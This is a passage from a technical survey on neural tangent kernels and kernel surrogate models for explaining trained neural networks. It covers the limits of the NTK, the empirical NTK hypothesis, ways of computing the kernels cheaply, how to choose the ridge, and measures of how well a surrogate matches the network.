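Ordinary networks are far from this limit. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how quickly test error falls as training data grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images and compared it with two kernels, using the same optimiser settings so that all three models would coincide at infinite width. Error fell roughly as n^−β for n training images, with β equal to 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the network's own kernel at initialization. Ten times the data would therefore halve the network's error but cut the kernels' errors by only 39% and 35%.

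The network in that comparison had 64 channels in its first layer. Versions with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, so even the widest network's exponent was well above the infinite-width kernel's. When Vyas and colleagues held the training set at 4,000 images, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it towards the kernel's. They point out that the equivalence applies when the width far exceeds the number of training examples, but in practice the width is usually far smaller than that number.

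### The feature-learning objection

One reason for the gap is that the kernel at initialization ignores the labels. Chen, He and Su (2020), in *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel*, illustrate this with two photographs, one of a dog and a chair and the other of a dog and a bench. A good kernel would give the pair a similarity near 1 for sorting dogs from cats and near −1 for sorting benches from chairs, but a kernel that ignores the labels gives the same value for both tasks. They also cite an earlier comparison on CIFAR-10, in which a 21-layer convolutional network reached 75.57% accuracy and its infinite-width kernel reached 64.09%.

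A trained network can adapt because its intermediate neurons come to respond to whatever matters for the task, such as curves or cats. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* explains why this feature learning is absent from the infinite-width limit. The output sums N contributions, so each needs to change by only about 1/N, and in the limit no neuron's function changes. A neuron that detects cars would have to exist by chance before training. For the same reason, training on one task would produce no new features that could help with another.

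One reader objected that combinations of neurons might still change even if no single neuron does. The author then narrowed the claim to say that the limit allows some transfer between tasks, but only where a feature is related to the output in the same way in both. The reader also mentioned a study in which tangent kernels had apparently worked for transfer, but the author found that the study took its kernel from a network already trained in the ordinary way. Such a kernel can contain learned features, so the study was not evidence about the kernel at initialization.

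The argument resumed in 2022 in the comments on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*. A commenter objected that the kernel theory cannot explain feature learning. The reply was that a theory could predict how networks generalise without describing their neurons, just as Bayesian updating on a fixed set of hypotheses involves no feature learning. The commenter answered that features clearly contribute to networks' performance, so any theory that predicts this performance will probably have to account for them, at least implicitly. The reply is logically right, since a fixed kernel could in principle have matched the networks' predictions, but the measurements by Vyas and colleagues count against the particular kernel the theory provides.

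In the same discussion, a co-author of the post described a small test of the infinite-width kernel. A three-layer network trained on five points tended to learn a curve with an odd bump on either side of zero. The kernel seemed to predict one bump, because it gave more probability to a higher value there. But the probability kept rising until the value reached about 3, far above the network's curve, and on the other side of zero the kernel gave more probability to a value in the opposite direction from the bump. The co-author suspected a misunderstanding of the theory or a mistake in the code, so the test is weak evidence against the theory. The missing initial function could distort any single run, but it would not explain a shape that tended to recur across runs.

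### Exact formulas for finite networks

Another approach drops the assumption that the kernel stays constant and follows it through training. With very small steps and squared error, the output at x changes at the rate Σᵢ k_t(x,xᵢ)eᵢ(t), where k_t is the tangent kernel at time t and eᵢ(t) is the label of example i minus the network's current output. Integrating over the whole run gives

F(x) = F₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ k_t(x,xᵢ)eᵢ(t) dt

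This holds for a differentiable network of any width. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, rewrites each integral as a weight times a path kernel, which is the tangent kernel added up along the path the parameters took during training. The weight is an average of eᵢ(t) over that path, in which moments with larger k_t(x,xᵢ) count more.

However, this average depends on x. Suppose training has two halves, each lasting one unit of time, and an example's error is 1 in the first half and 0.2 in the second. Its similarity to one new input is 1 and then 3, and to another is 3 and then 1. The path kernel is 4 for both inputs, but the example's weight is 0.4 for the first input and 0.8 for the second.

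Domingos acknowledges that the weights depend on the input x but argues that they play much the same role as in an ordinary kernel machine. The difference is serious for someone who wants to inspect the model, because there is no single list of example weights and the network's function is not guaranteed to belong to the path kernel's function space. If the weights can vary with x, a weighted sum of similarities can represent almost any function. A single example x₁ with weight F(x)/k(x,x₁) reproduces F(x) wherever k(x,x₁) is not zero.

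Domingos also argues that the theorem casts doubt on the view that deep networks discover new representations. That doesn't follow, because the path kernel depends on the parameters at every stage of training and so already includes any features the network learned.

In 2023, *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* dealt with both the varying weights and the assumption of very small steps. Each real training step moves the parameters in a straight line, using training gradients computed at the start of the step. The exact change in the output at a new input x therefore depends on the gradient at x averaged along that line, but on the training examples' gradients only at its starting point. Summing these changes over all steps reproduces the network. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, the weights no longer depend on x if the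 outputs are log-probabilities, because the derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs is then constant. The paper also sets the final layer to zero at the start, so that the initial output is the same for every input.

Treating the two inputs differently can make k(x,x') differ from k(x',x). The function is then not an inner product of feature vectors, so it has no associated function space or norm, and its matrix may lack perpendicular eigendirections. The paper restores symmetry by labelling every input as either a training point or a new point and using the matching kind of gradient for each. This gives a valid kernel, but its value for an image can jump depending on whether that exact image was in the training set. Because the loss derivatives are constant, the weights are the same for every training example in a class, so all the information about which examples mattered is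 in the kernel.

Computing the exact kernel also requires the model's parameters from every training step, which few people save. The researchers saved them in the paper's experiment with handwritten digits. The calculation also needs the training data and, if each step used only part of it, a list of which examples each step used. For the text classifier with 1.6 million parameters mentioned in the first section, saving 10,000 training steps at four bytes per parameter would take about 64 gigabytes. Someone who has only the finished network cannot reconstruct the path it took during training. The kernel is also not unique, because connecting the same saved states by a different route gives another kernel with the same predictions. On a synthetic problem with three classes, the formula matched a small network's outputs to within machine precision.

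### The empirical NTK hypothesis

The empirical NTK hypothesis is a bolder and much cheaper proposal. According to it, the trained network is approximately

F(x) ≈ k(x,X)K⁻¹y

where k is the empirical NTK after training, X the training inputs and y their labels. The kernel is allowed to have changed in the meantime, so the feature-learning objection does not rule the hypothesis out. But the lazy-regime proof doesn't support it either, because the network learned under a series of earlier kernels and the formula uses only the last one.

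Atanasov and colleagues found conditions under which the final kernel is enough to describe the trained network. If the initial weights are very small, the kernel is small too, and the outputs hardly change at first. During this time the kernel can align with the directions that matter for the task. If it then grows only in overall scale, learning speeds up but ends at the same function, because multiplying k and K by the same number leaves k(x,X)K⁻¹ unchanged. That function is the regression with the final kernel, up to an error that shrinks with the initial weights. They call this silent alignment because the kernel aligns before the loss visibly falls.

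The analysis covers networks without nonlinearities, trained on whitened data (inputs rescaled to vary equally in all directions). Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, and a network learns the corresponding parts of its task at different times. The kernel then keeps changing shape while the loss is falling, so the argument no longer holds.

### Testing the hypothesis

The main tests date from 2020 to 2022 and used image classifiers that are small by current standards. Most of the tests compared error rates, although the hypothesis is about agreement on individual inputs.

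In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for varying lengths of time, then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point and trained that further. Switching after three or four epochs (passes through the training data) gave at most a third of the error of a model linearised at the start. Switching somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 matched the network's error after all 200 epochs. These results show that the kernel acquires useful features early. They are less informative about the hypothesis, because the linear model started from the partly trained network's outputs and Fort and colleagues chose the stopping point with the lowest test error.

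Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, used only the network's kernel and the labels to fit hard-margin support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. Long chose them because earlier theory predicts that, under certain conditions, a fully trained classifier is equivalent to a support vector machine that uses the classifier's final kernel. The tasks were telling 3 from 8 and 5 from 6 in handwritten digits, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with ten runs for each setting. For much of training, the support vector machine had a considerably lower test error than the network that supplied its kernel, before the network caught up. In a separate experiment with different learning rates, however, the support vector machine still did better on 3 versus 8 after the network had fitted its training data almost perfectly. Long concludes that this network was not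 approximating the widest-gap classifier for its kernel.

A task on which training makes the kernel worse is a more discriminating test. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, created one by labelling CIFAR-10 images according to the sign of the 400th eigendirection of a ResNet18's initial kernel. A linear model with the initial kernel generalised fairly well. The trained network did much worse, and a linear model with the trained network's kernel had a similarly low test accuracy. That model did not start from the network's outputs, so whatever made the network generalise badly was also present in its kernel. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that training mostly aligns the kernel with the labels and leaves the relative strength of other directions much as it was. This speeds up fitting, but it hurts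 generalisation when the labels are a poor match for the network's inductive bias.

Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1, then compared its output on each test image with that of kernel regression. Regression with the network's final kernel reproduced the outputs closely, but regression with its initial kernel did not. They obtained a similar result with 1,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images from two classes, and a strong correlation for a larger residual network trained on only 100 images. As they undid the whitening, the match weakened, though the final kernel still predicted the network's outputs much better than the initial kernel did. Ordinary images are not whitened, so we should expect the weaker match in practice.

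Vyas and colleagues tested how far a trained kernel can be reused. They trained networks on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 images and fitted each final kernel to 500 images. The kernels kept improving as the network's training set grew, so the extra images were still contributing useful features. When they took the kernel from a network trained on a fixed number of images and fitted it to larger sets, its error fell more slowly than that of networks trained on those sets. This rules out learning a good kernel once from a small sample and relying on regression from then on. It does not directly contradict the hypothesis, which is about kernels from networks trained on all the data used in the regression. In some settings, the kernel also improved steadily through most of training, whereas Fort and Long had reported that it improved quickly at first and slowly later.

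More recent work has not settled the question. The superconductor study by Kaplan and colleagues is in effect another test, but it too compared only average errors. The hypothesis is still a conjecture, as Lin called it. It has held up in some cases, but nobody has a general rule for when it applies.

### Why an output-fitted surrogate doesn't need the hypothesis

The error of the hypothesis at an input x splits into two parts:

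F(x) − k(x,X)K⁻¹y = [F(x) − k(x,X)K⁻¹F(X)] + k(x,X)K⁻¹(F(X) − y)

The bracketed term is the error of the surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. The other term is the gap from the previous section between the output fit and the label fit, and it can be large even when the bracketed term is close to zero.

Where the two fits coincide, the surrogate is accurate only where the hypothesis is accurate. But an analyst can also fit the surrogate to the network's outputs on inputs outside the training set. Since F lies in the function space of its own kernel, each added input at λ = 0 either reduces the surrogate's distance from F in that space's norm or leaves it unchanged, however the network was trained.

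Suppose the quadratic neuron from the first section was trained on a single example, x = 1 with label 4.5, which it fits exactly. Regression on that label with the neuron's own kernel predicts 0.73 at x = 0 and 0.03 at x = −1. The neuron outputs 0.5 at both, so the hypothesis is false for this network. If x = −1 is also in the fitting set, with the neuron's output of 0.5 as its target, the surrogate equals the network at every input.

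## Choosing and computing the kernel

The empirical NTK's function space is guaranteed to contain F, but the kernel matrix is often too large to store. Only some of the kernels that need less memory or compute have the same guarantee.

### Kernels that use only the inputs

A Gaussian kernel on raw inputs needs nothing from the network except its outputs. The Matérn kernel is a common alternative:

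k(x,x') = θ₀(1 + √5r + 5r²/3)exp(−√5r)

Here θ₀ sets the overall size, and r is the distance between the inputs after dividing each coordinate by its own length scale. Both kernels rely on nearby inputs having similar outputs. This works badly for images, because moving a dog a few pixels to the left produces an image that is far from the original in pixel distance but barely changes a good classifier's output. The surrogate would therefore need examples of dogs in many positions.

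Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, set the length scales and similar quantities from the behaviour of networks. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the kernel gives the covariance between any two values. Its average prediction is the kernel ridge formula, with the noise variance as λ. Li and colleagues train many networks of one design, record their predictions, and choose the kernel settings that make those predictions most probable. For one network, with A = K + λI, this means maximising

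−½F(X)ᵀA⁻¹F(X) − ½log|A|

up to a constant. At λ = 0, F(X)ᵀA⁻¹F(X) is the supervision complexity from the section on targets, so the first term favours kernels for which the outputs are simple. The second term penalises kernels flexible enough to produce almost any outputs. In one experiment, 20 networks learned sums of sine waves, and the fitted kernel contained higher and higher frequencies as training went on. This agrees with earlier findings that networks learn slow variations first. But such a kernel describes what networks of one design have in common. The individual network enters only through the regression targets.

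### The last layer and the full tangent kernel

If the final layer has a bias, the last-layer kernel is 1 + h(x)·h(x'), where h(x) is that layer's input vector. In *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression*, Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2024) write the empirical NTK as this kernel plus a contribution from the earlier layers. They point out that the last-layer kernel takes no more computation than running the network on the inputs.

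With this kernel, even a perfect match to the network is no evidence about its earlier layers. If h has 512 entries, 513 fitting inputs with linearly independent features determine F completely, and at λ = 0 the surrogate equals the network everywhere. This only recovers the final layer, whose weights the analyst already had. The kernel can still show which inputs have similar values of h.

With C classes, the empirical NTK assigns each pair of inputs a C-by-C table, whose entry for classes c and d is ∇F_c(x)·∇F_d(x'). Let w_c be the final weights for class c, and let T(x,x') be the corresponding table for the entries of h. The entry is then

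w_cᵀT(x,x')w_d

plus 1 + h(x)·h(x') if c = d. Entries with c ≠ d describe how correcting one class's logit changes another's. A regression on the full table can therefore use the network's "dog" output on one photograph to predict its "cat" output on another. A simpler option is to fit each class separately with its own kernel ∇F_c(x)·∇F_c(x'), as Mahowald and colleagues do. Each logit lies in the function space of its own kernel, so this loses no guarantee.

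### One kernel for all classes

Separate kernels still need C matrices. The trace kernel needs only one, because it adds the class kernels together:

k(x,x') = Σ_c ∇F_c(x)·∇F_c(x')

The pseudo-NTK instead adds the logits before taking the gradient. With S = F₁ + … + F_C, it is

k(x,x') = ∇S(x)·∇S(x')/C

This takes one gradient per input, while the trace kernel takes C. Both kernels are sums that include the last-layer kernel. Adding another valid kernel to it only appends features, which can be given coefficients of zero, so every logit remains in the function space.

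Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the pseudo-NTK approaches the full kernel as a randomly initialised network gets wider, with a relative error that shrinks like one over the square root of the width. The proof doesn't cover trained networks. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the two kernel matrices grew less similar during training, yet regressions with them soon gave nearly identical predictions. This may be because their formula adds a kernel correction to the network's own output, and the correction is proportional to the remaining training errors. If they took that output from the same stage of training as the kernel, the correction would vanish as the network fitted its labels, whichever kernel was used. An output-fitted surrogate doesn't start from the network's output, so the result is weak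 evidence that the pseudo-NTK can replace the full kernel in such a surrogate.

The pseudo-NTK may also be a poor choice after training with cross-entropy. This loss doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount, so the gradients for the C rows of final weights add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the rows, s = w₁ + … + w_C, at its random starting value, and a penalty on the weights shrinks it. The earlier layers contribute only the term sᵀT(x,x')s/C to the pseudo-NTK. This term measures how those layers affect the sum of the logits, which has no effect on the predicted probabilities. As s shrinks toward zero, the term vanishes and only the last-layer kernel remains. The trace kernel avoids this cancellation between rows because it adds up w_cᵀT(x,x')w_c over the classes.

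For language models, which have one output per vocabulary item, the sum may be the only version that is practical to compute. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses the sum to select training data and reports that it preserves the relative sizes of kernel values. That is enough for ranking examples, but regression also inverts the kernel matrix, which makes it more sensitive to errors.

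Engel and colleagues divide the trace kernel by the lengths of the two feature vectors:

k(x,x')/√(k(x,x)k(x',x'))

This cosine normalisation gives every input a similarity of 1 with itself and stops inputs with large gradients from dominating. It also breaks the guarantee, because F is linear in the original features but generally not in the rescaled ones. For the quadratic neuron from the first section, the ordinary empirical NTK fitted at x = 1 and x = −1 reproduced the neuron's output of 0.5 at x = 0, but the normalised kernel fitted to the same two outputs predicts 2.91. In large networks, a few thousand examples can't determine F anyway, so the more even weighting may matter more than the lost guarantee, and Engel and colleagues got closer matches with it. Some software applies this normalisation routinely. *Neural Tangent Kernels for Complex Genetic Risk Prediction* (2025) lists rescaling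 the diagonal to 1 among its steps for numerical stability, but this also changes the model.

### Learned kernels and the loss kernel

Akbarnejad, Bigras and Ray (2021), in *GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks*, learn a kernel that makes the surrogate match the network it explains. For each output of that network, which stays fixed, a second neural network maps inputs to vectors, and the kernel is the inner product of those vectors. Training adjusts the second network until a Gaussian process with this kernel, fitted to the first network's outputs, agrees with the first network. It gives less weight to disagreements where the process is uncertain. The outputs of the process and the first network correlated almost perfectly on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and images of colon tissue. The correlation was lower on a set of 2,000 photographs of dogs and wolves, and Akbarnejad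 and colleagues suspect the set was too small.

The similarities now come from the second network, and a flexible enough kernel can match F while grouping inputs in a way that bears little relation to how the first network processes them. GPEX's heatmaps of matching image regions have the same limitation.

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) perturbs the trained parameters at random, favouring perturbations that keep the training loss low, and records the loss on every example. The kernel is the covariance of two examples' losses across these perturbations. If the perturbations were small and equally likely in every direction, the covariance of two outputs would be proportional to the empirical NTK, ∇F(x)·∇F(x'). Using losses instead of outputs multiplies this by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at each example, which is close to zero where the network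 already fits the label.

In a small transformer trained on modular addition and modular division, the covariances between the two tasks were close to zero, as expected if the network solves them with separate parameters. Computing the kernel for 10,000 ImageNet photographs took three hours on four A100 processors. This kind of kernel is better suited to mapping a dataset than to building a surrogate. Computing a loss requires a label, so the surrogate couldn't predict the network's output on an unlabelled input. F also may not lie in the kernel's function space.

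### What the matrices cost

For 10,000 inputs and 10 classes, the full empirical NTK is a 100,000 × 100,000 matrix, which takes 40 GB to store in 32-bit numbers.

| Kernel | Storage for 10,000 inputs, 10 classes | Function space sure to contain the logits? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or Matérn on raw inputs | 0.4 GB | No |
| Last-layer | 0.4 GB | Yes |
| Full empirical NTK | 40 GB | Yes |
| Separate empirical NTK per class | 4 GB | Yes |
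| Trace | 0.4 GB | Yes |
| Pseudo-NTK | 0.4 GB | Yes |
| Cosine-normalised trace | 0.4 GB | No |

The storage needed for a kernel matrix grows with the square of the number of inputs. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in 64-bit numbers, Mohamadi and colleagues put the full kernel at about 1.8 terabytes and the pseudo-NTK at about 18 GB. The arithmetic needed to solve the regression grows with the cube of the matrix size, so with 10 classes the full kernel takes about 1,000 times as much as a single kernel shared by all classes.

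The gradients take up more space than the matrix. Lin calculates that the gradients for 1,000 inputs to a language model with 100 million parameters and 100 effective classes would take up 40,000 GB. An analyst can save space by computing the gradients in blocks and discarding them, but then has to recompute many of them.

### Making the tangent kernel affordable

One remedy is to shorten each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a length of about 8 ln(n)/ε² is enough to preserve all squared distances among n vectors to within a fraction ε. For 10,000 gradients and ε = 0.1, that is about 7,400 numbers, regardless of how many parameters the network has. Engel and colleagues use 10,240. For a network with 10 million parameters and 10 classes, this length reduces the storage for the gradients of 10,000 inputs from 4 TB to about 4 GB. Engel and colleagues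 recommend the projected trace kernel when there are few outputs and note that the projected pseudo-NTK may be the only feasible choice when there are many.

The error in a projected similarity is roughly ε times the product of the two gradients' lengths, so it can exceed the similarity of two nearly unrelated inputs. Projection can also remove F from the function space. An analyst can prevent this by projecting only the earlier layers' gradients and adding the exact last-layer kernel, which takes little computation.

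Another remedy is to avoid forming the kernel matrix K. If J is the table of gradients, with one row per input, then K = JJᵀ and Kv = J(Jᵀv) for any vector v. Standard software computes Jᵀv with a backward pass and multiplies the result by J with a forward pass. Lin uses 2k of these products with K in Lanczos iteration to approximate the k eigendirections with the largest eigenvalues. The conjugate gradient method uses the same kind of product to solve the regression, though it may need many of them if the eigenvalues differ greatly in size. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) describes the gentk software package, which provides these products and randomised estimates of quantities such as the sum of the eigenvalues.

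Lin gives another shortcut for language models. The output matrix, which turns the final hidden vector into vocabulary scores, also relates the kernel of the scores to the kernel of the hidden vector, which has far fewer entries. As written, this relation omits the gradients with respect to the output matrix itself. Leaving them out matters little for finding eigendirections of the earlier layers, but a surrogate must include them because they supply the last-layer kernel.

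*Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) estimates the kernel matrix K from a random vector v, using one extra forward and backward pass over the data. The estimate, Kvvᵀ, averages to K over many random v. A single estimate has rank one, so it may be good enough for a rough total but not when the analyst has to invert the matrix.

Inducing points reduce the number of examples instead. The surrogate becomes a weighted sum of similarities to m chosen inputs Z, while the regression still uses the network's outputs on all N fitting inputs:

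g(x) = k(x,Z)(K_ZX K_XZ + λK_ZZ)⁻¹K_ZX F(X)

The subscripts show which inputs each block of the kernel compares. With N = 10,000 and m = 500, the main calculation takes about 2.5 billion multiplications, compared with about 330 billion for the full regression. The surrogate also has only 500 weights to inspect instead of 10,000, but it can no longer match every output exactly, even at λ = 0.

### The distilled NTK

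Mahowald and colleagues combined several of these ideas in February 2026. They first replace the dataset with a small set of synthetic images, optimised so that their internal features resemble those of real images. They then randomly project the gradients and combine the results into an even smaller set, using eigenvectors of the kernel matrix as coefficients.

They report 20 to 100 times fewer gradient calculations and overall savings of up to five orders of magnitude over direct computation. Much of this saving comes from projection, as they report a gain of one to two orders of magnitude over projection alone. The main tests used a ResNet-18 image classifier on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 500 synthetic images. For each class, between 31 and 41 eigendirections accounted for 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues. With five synthetic gradients, the regression had 76% accuracy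 and chose the same class as the network on 78% of test images.

The paper is not consistent about its regression targets. Its appendix defines them as the network's outputs, and a footnote explains that the aim is to reconstruct a given model, not to build the most accurate one. But the experiments, as described in the main text, fit the soft labels (class scores between 0 and 1) that come with the synthetic images, mixed in the same proportions as the gradients. If these labels are the network's own probabilities, they are closely related to its outputs, but the surrogate still isn't fitted to logits. Using the network's logits on the synthetic images would be an easy change. A logit is linear in its gradient features, so mixing the logits in the same proportions as the gradients gives exactly the right target for each mixed gradient.

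According to the appendix, a finite trained network doesn't lie exactly in its kernel's function space. This is true for log-probabilities, the outputs used there, but not for logits from a linear last layer.

The last stage is unsuitable for someone who wants to inspect examples, because each weight in the final regression belongs to a mixture of gradients from synthetic images. Inducing points chosen from real data save less computation, but each weight then belongs to a real example.

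### Fitting the surrogate

The analyst first chooses the fitting inputs, which should resemble the inputs on which the network is to be explained and should not all come from the training set. The power function from the section on targets can help to fill gaps. The analyst computes it for a pool of candidates, adds the candidate with the largest value to the fitting inputs, and repeats. Used alone, this procedure selects unusual inputs such as corrupted images, so it works best as a supplement to a random sample. Some inputs must be held out of the fit for choosing λ, and others for the final check. Near-copies of an image should all go into the same set, whether that set is used for fitting, choosing λ or the final check.

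The analyst next records the network's logits with random components such as dropout switched off. The gradients must come from the same parameters and settings, or the kernel will describe a slightly different function from the one that produced the targets. After computing the kernel entries in blocks, the analyst averages the matrix with its transpose to remove small asymmetries from rounding.

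The ridge pulls predictions towards zero, which is an arbitrary value for a logit. For example, if the surrogate is fitted with λ = 0.1 to a single example that has an output of 12 and a similarity of 1 to itself, it predicts 10.9 for that example. Subtracting the average output before the fit and adding it back afterwards makes the ridge pull predictions towards the average instead. Adding a constant to every kernel entry has a similar effect, and a larger constant makes the ridge shrink the overall level less. A kernel that includes the gradient of a final bias already contains a constant of 1 in every entry.

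To choose λ, the analyst fits the surrogate at values spaced by factors of ten and keeps the value whose predictions are closest to the network's outputs on the held-out inputs. Accuracy on labels is the wrong criterion because it can favour a λ that corrects the network's mistakes. The range should scale with the average diagonal entry of K, since multiplying a kernel by 100 requires a λ 100 times as large for the same fit. The value of 10⁻⁴ that Mahowald and colleagues use is therefore a poor guide for a kernel on another scale.

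Trying many values of λ takes little computation after one eigendecomposition, K = UΣUᵀ, because the weights are then U(Σ + λI)⁻¹UᵀF(X) for any λ. The error at xᵢ when the fit leaves that example out is exactly αᵢ divided by the i-th diagonal entry of (K + λI)⁻¹. In the two-point example from the section on targets, the weights were 1 and 0, and both diagonal entries are 4/3 at λ = 0. The errors are therefore 0.75 and 0, so a fit to the first example alone exactly predicts the network's output on the second. Leave-one-out errors are too optimistic when the fitting set contains near-duplicates.

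It is better to solve for the weights with a Cholesky factorisation than to compute the inverse of K + λI. The factorisation writes K + λI as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal. Two rounds of substitution then give the weights, and the same L serves every class that shares the kernel. With a last-layer kernel and many examples, the main calculation can instead use a matrix only as wide as the feature vector. Akbarnejad and colleagues do this for matrices of the form AAᵀ + λI, where A has many more rows than columns.

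### Why noiseless targets still need a ridge

The network's outputs are deterministic, but the computer stores them with limited precision. Suppose two fitting inputs have similarity 1 to themselves and 1 − 10⁻⁸ to each other, and the network outputs 10 on both. The weights should be about 5 each. A 32-bit output near 10 can be off by about a millionth. If the two recorded outputs differ by that much, the weights at λ = 0 become about 55 and −45. Predictions hardly change, because the two similarities are almost equal and the weights still add up to 10. But an analyst reading the weights would conclude that one input strongly supports the output and the other, nearly identical input strongly opposes it. A ridge of 10⁻⁴ brings the weights back to about 5.005 and 4.995.

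Rounding affects the kernel matrix as well. In 32-bit numbers, 1 − 10⁻⁸ is stored as 1, so the matrix in this example has no inverse. A last-layer kernel matrix has no inverse even in exact arithmetic once there are more examples than features. In other cases, rounding turns tiny eigenvalues slightly negative and the Cholesky factorisation fails. Working in 64-bit numbers helps, but λ should still be larger than the likely error in the eigenvalues. Random projection introduces much larger errors than rounding. Mahowald and colleagues derive an error bound for projection that grows like 1/λ². The bound is very conservative, but an approximate kernel will generally need a larger λ than an exact one.

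Too large a ridge shrinks the predictions and also removes the correction for overlap between examples. As λ grows, the weights approach F(X)/λ, so each prediction approaches a similarity-weighted sum of the network's outputs, scaled by 1/λ. In the two-point example, the weights of 1 and 0 become 0.089 and 0.041 at λ = 10, so the redundant example counts almost half as much as the other. If the held-out error barely changes over a range of λ, the smallest value at which the weights stay stable is usually the best choice.

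## Checking that the surrogate matches the network

At λ = 0, any kernel with an invertible matrix on the fitting set gives a surrogate that reproduces the network's outputs there exactly. A match on the fitting set is therefore no evidence that the surrogate describes the network. For example, suppose the network outputs 1 and 0.5 on two fitting examples, and the kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others. The kernel matrix is the identity, so the weights are 1 and 0.5 and the fit is perfect. But the surrogate predicts 0 for every new input, because each new input has similarity 0 to both examples.

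A Gaussian kernel comes close to treating all distinct inputs as unrelated when γ is too small. If an input's nearest fitting example is 5γ away, their similarity is about 10⁻¹¹. The leave-one-out formula from the previous section reveals this problem without extra data. With a kernel that treats the two examples as unrelated, the errors are 1 and 0.5, the same as the network's outputs. With a similarity of 0.5 between the examples, the errors were 0.75 and 0.

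### When a match on new inputs is also empty

Testing on held-out inputs reveals when a surrogate has only memorised its targets, but even a perfect match on them can be uninformative. This is clearest with the last-layer kernel. As the previous section explained, an unpenalised fit to the network's outputs with enough examples equals the network everywhere, but only because it recovers the final layer's weights. Qadeer and colleagues similarly point out that training a model with this kernel is the same as training the network's last layer further.

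The held-out match would be just as perfect if the earlier layers were random or if the network had learned from shuffled labels. Yeh and colleagues found this kind of match between VGG-16 and its refitted last layer, with near-perfect correlation. They rightly called it a sanity check, because it confirms that the refit worked and that the example weights belong to the right network.

The full empirical NTK would also match the network perfectly with enough examples, possibly millions. Fidelity is therefore easier to interpret alongside the number of fitting examples. Suppose a kernel has p features that vary equally in all directions, and F has no preferred direction among them. With n examples, R² on new inputs would be about n/p. A last-layer kernel with 513 features would reach about 0.5 with 256 examples, while the empirical NTK of a text classifier with 1.6 million parameters would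 reach about 0.0006 with 1,000.

If 1,000 examples gave that classifier's surrogate an R² of 0.9, F would have to lie mostly along directions that the surrogate can learn from a small sample. That would be informative, but less so than the comparison with 0.0006 suggests, because real features vary far more in some directions than in others and many kernels can fit a smooth function from a modest sample. The analyst needs to know how well other kernels do with the same examples.

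### What each measure can miss

The natural first measure for an output-fitted surrogate is R² on held-out logits:

R² = 1 − Σ(F(x) − g(x))²/Σ(F(x) − F̄)²

Here F̄ is the network's average output over the held-out inputs. The formula doesn't involve the labels, so a high R² doesn't mean the surrogate predicts them accurately, as Eshbaugh found. R² does fall when the surrogate's predictions are on the wrong scale. For example, if the average logit is zero and a large ridge makes every prediction half the network's output, R² is 0.75, while the correlation between F and g is still 1.

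R² can be high just because the surrogate separates the classes. Suppose a two-class network's logits cluster around 10 for dogs and −10 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster. A surrogate that outputs exactly 10 for every dog and −10 for every cat has an R² of 0.99, but it can't show why the network is more confident about one dog than another. Computing R² within each class reveals this, because both values are 0.

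An average can also hide a few large errors, so the analyst should report the largest error and a high percentile too. The largest error matters for decisions because both models choose the same class for an input if the surrogate's error on every logit is less than half the gap between the network's two highest logits. But the maximum covers only the inputs in the sample. If none of 3,000 random held-out inputs has an error above some limit, at 95% confidence such errors affect no more than about 0.1% of inputs from the same source, though errors may be much larger on inputs from other sources.

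Label agreement is the share of inputs for which the surrogate and the network choose the same class. It is easy to understand but flatters accurate models. Two unrelated two-class models that are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of inputs by chance. The more revealing inputs are those the network gets wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image classifiers with people, corrects for chance using Cohen's kappa:

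κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For the two models with 95% accuracy, c_exp is 0.905, so a c_obs of 0.95 gives a κ of only 0.47.

Kappa still depends on accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) proves that a difference between the models' accuracies limits how high κ can be. With accuracies of 95% and 90%, κ can't exceed 0.64. This matters less for a surrogate than for comparing a network with people, because a perfect surrogate would have the network's accuracy. A more serious limitation is that if the network is right on every test input, κ is 0 for any surrogate that makes a mistake.

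The last common measure, Kendall's rank correlation τ, uses pairs of inputs. A pair is concordant if both models give the higher score to the same input, and discordant if they don't. τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a value of 0.8 means that the models order 90% of pairs the same way. Because τ uses only the order, it doesn't detect errors of scale or level. It also counts a swap between probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999 as heavily as one between 0.1 and 0.9.

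### Engel and colleagues' experiments

Engel and colleagues tested in the most detail whether these kernels can reproduce a network's individual outputs. Their surrogates are weighted sums of similarities to the training examples, plus a constant for each class. They fitted the weights to the training labels with cross-entropy rather than to the network's outputs with squared error, so the surrogates could not have matched the network simply because they were fitted to its outputs.

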